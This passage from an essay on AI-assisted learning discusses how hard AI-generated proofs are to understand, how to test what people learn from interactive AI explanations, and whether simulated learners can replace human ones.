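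Lean can verify that a proof is correct without making it easier to understand. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models, is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days, and the reader would still have to work out which lines contained the main ideas.

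In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn considers current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He describes many AI solutions as messy and poorly motivated, even when they contain new ideas. He also doubts that better writing would be enough. In his view, no book, teacher or personal tutor can give someone deep understanding, because learners have to question an idea and rebuild it for themselves. He gives Maryna Viazovska's answer to a problem he had tried to solve for years as an example of a valuable solution, because it opened up further work he could contribute to.

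Cohn's example suggests a demanding way to test whether people have learned a subject from a model, which is to see what they can do next without it. This takes time that mathematicians may not have. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) recalls fellow students who could understand new ideas but needed much longer than the best in the class. Most of them gave up on research. He expects all mathematicians to experience what those students felt. A study that tests people an hour after a lesson could miss understanding that takes months to develop.

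None of these tests would show whether someone understands the model. A mathematician could master a proof and still not know which problems the system would fail on. Conversely, the radiologist learned when to distrust her model without learning anything new about hearts.

### When the learner's replies shape the lesson

A heatmap is easy to test, at least in principle, because researchers can show the same one to 100 people, show nothing to another 100 and compare the two groups' predictions. In a conversation, each of the person's replies affects what the model writes next, so no two people receive the same explanation. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop".

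Researchers can assign people at random to a teaching model or to a fixed text and compare the average results. Finding out which part of the conversation helped is much harder, because learners who ask good questions get more useful replies but might also have learned more from a textbook. Even among experts with the same training, some prefer words and others pictures. A slight rewording of a question can also change a model's replies a great deal. Fixing the model's random choices would make its replies more repeatable, but would not remove the differences between people.

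Having a second learner read the finished conversation can partly separate the effect of its content from the effect of taking part. Suppose people correctly predict 50 per cent of a model's answers without a lesson, 60 per cent after reading someone else's conversation and 80 per cent after having their own. The content would account for 10 points, and taking part would account for the other 20. Those 20 points would include the effects of both the learner's effort in replying and the model's adjustments to the learner. A third group could help separate these two effects by talking to a model that asks for predictions but doesn't adjust its explanations in response.

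The final test needs to be independent of the model that does the teaching. If the model chooses the test cases, it can teach exactly what those cases require, and a learner who can consult the model during the test may only be copying its answers. Sometimes the goal is to improve the model, for instance by having it identify the documents it needs. Kim and colleagues concede that a test may then measure only the improvement, which another method might have achieved without anyone understanding more.

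### Can simulated learners stand in?

Kim and colleagues did not test their suggestion that language models could replace human learners during development. The chess study comes closer to a test because it used an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose which concepts to teach grandmasters. The grandmasters then improved on eight of the 13 concepts they studied.

The grandmasters studied only concepts that the simulated student had learned, so that result doesn't show that the student's success predicts theirs. If they had improved just as often on the concepts it failed to learn, filtering those out would have been useless. The student also learned differently, by adjusting its weights over many passes, while each grandmaster saw only four worked examples per concept.

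Using a language model as the learner creates further problems, because the model may already know what the lesson is supposed to teach and may respond to wording that means nothing to a person. For example, the word "lack" made Gemini's answers shorter, but a human reading that word would learn nothing about short answers.

Researchers can check a simulated learner in two ways before relying on it. First, before any lesson, it should make the same wrong predictions as real people, such as expecting the diagnosis to change when someone swaps the X-ray. Second, when researchers compare several lessons, the ones that help it most should also help people most. The second check requires human results for at least some of the lessons, and researchers would have to repeat it for new kinds of learner, since a simulated learner that behaves like a radiologist may not behave like a patient.
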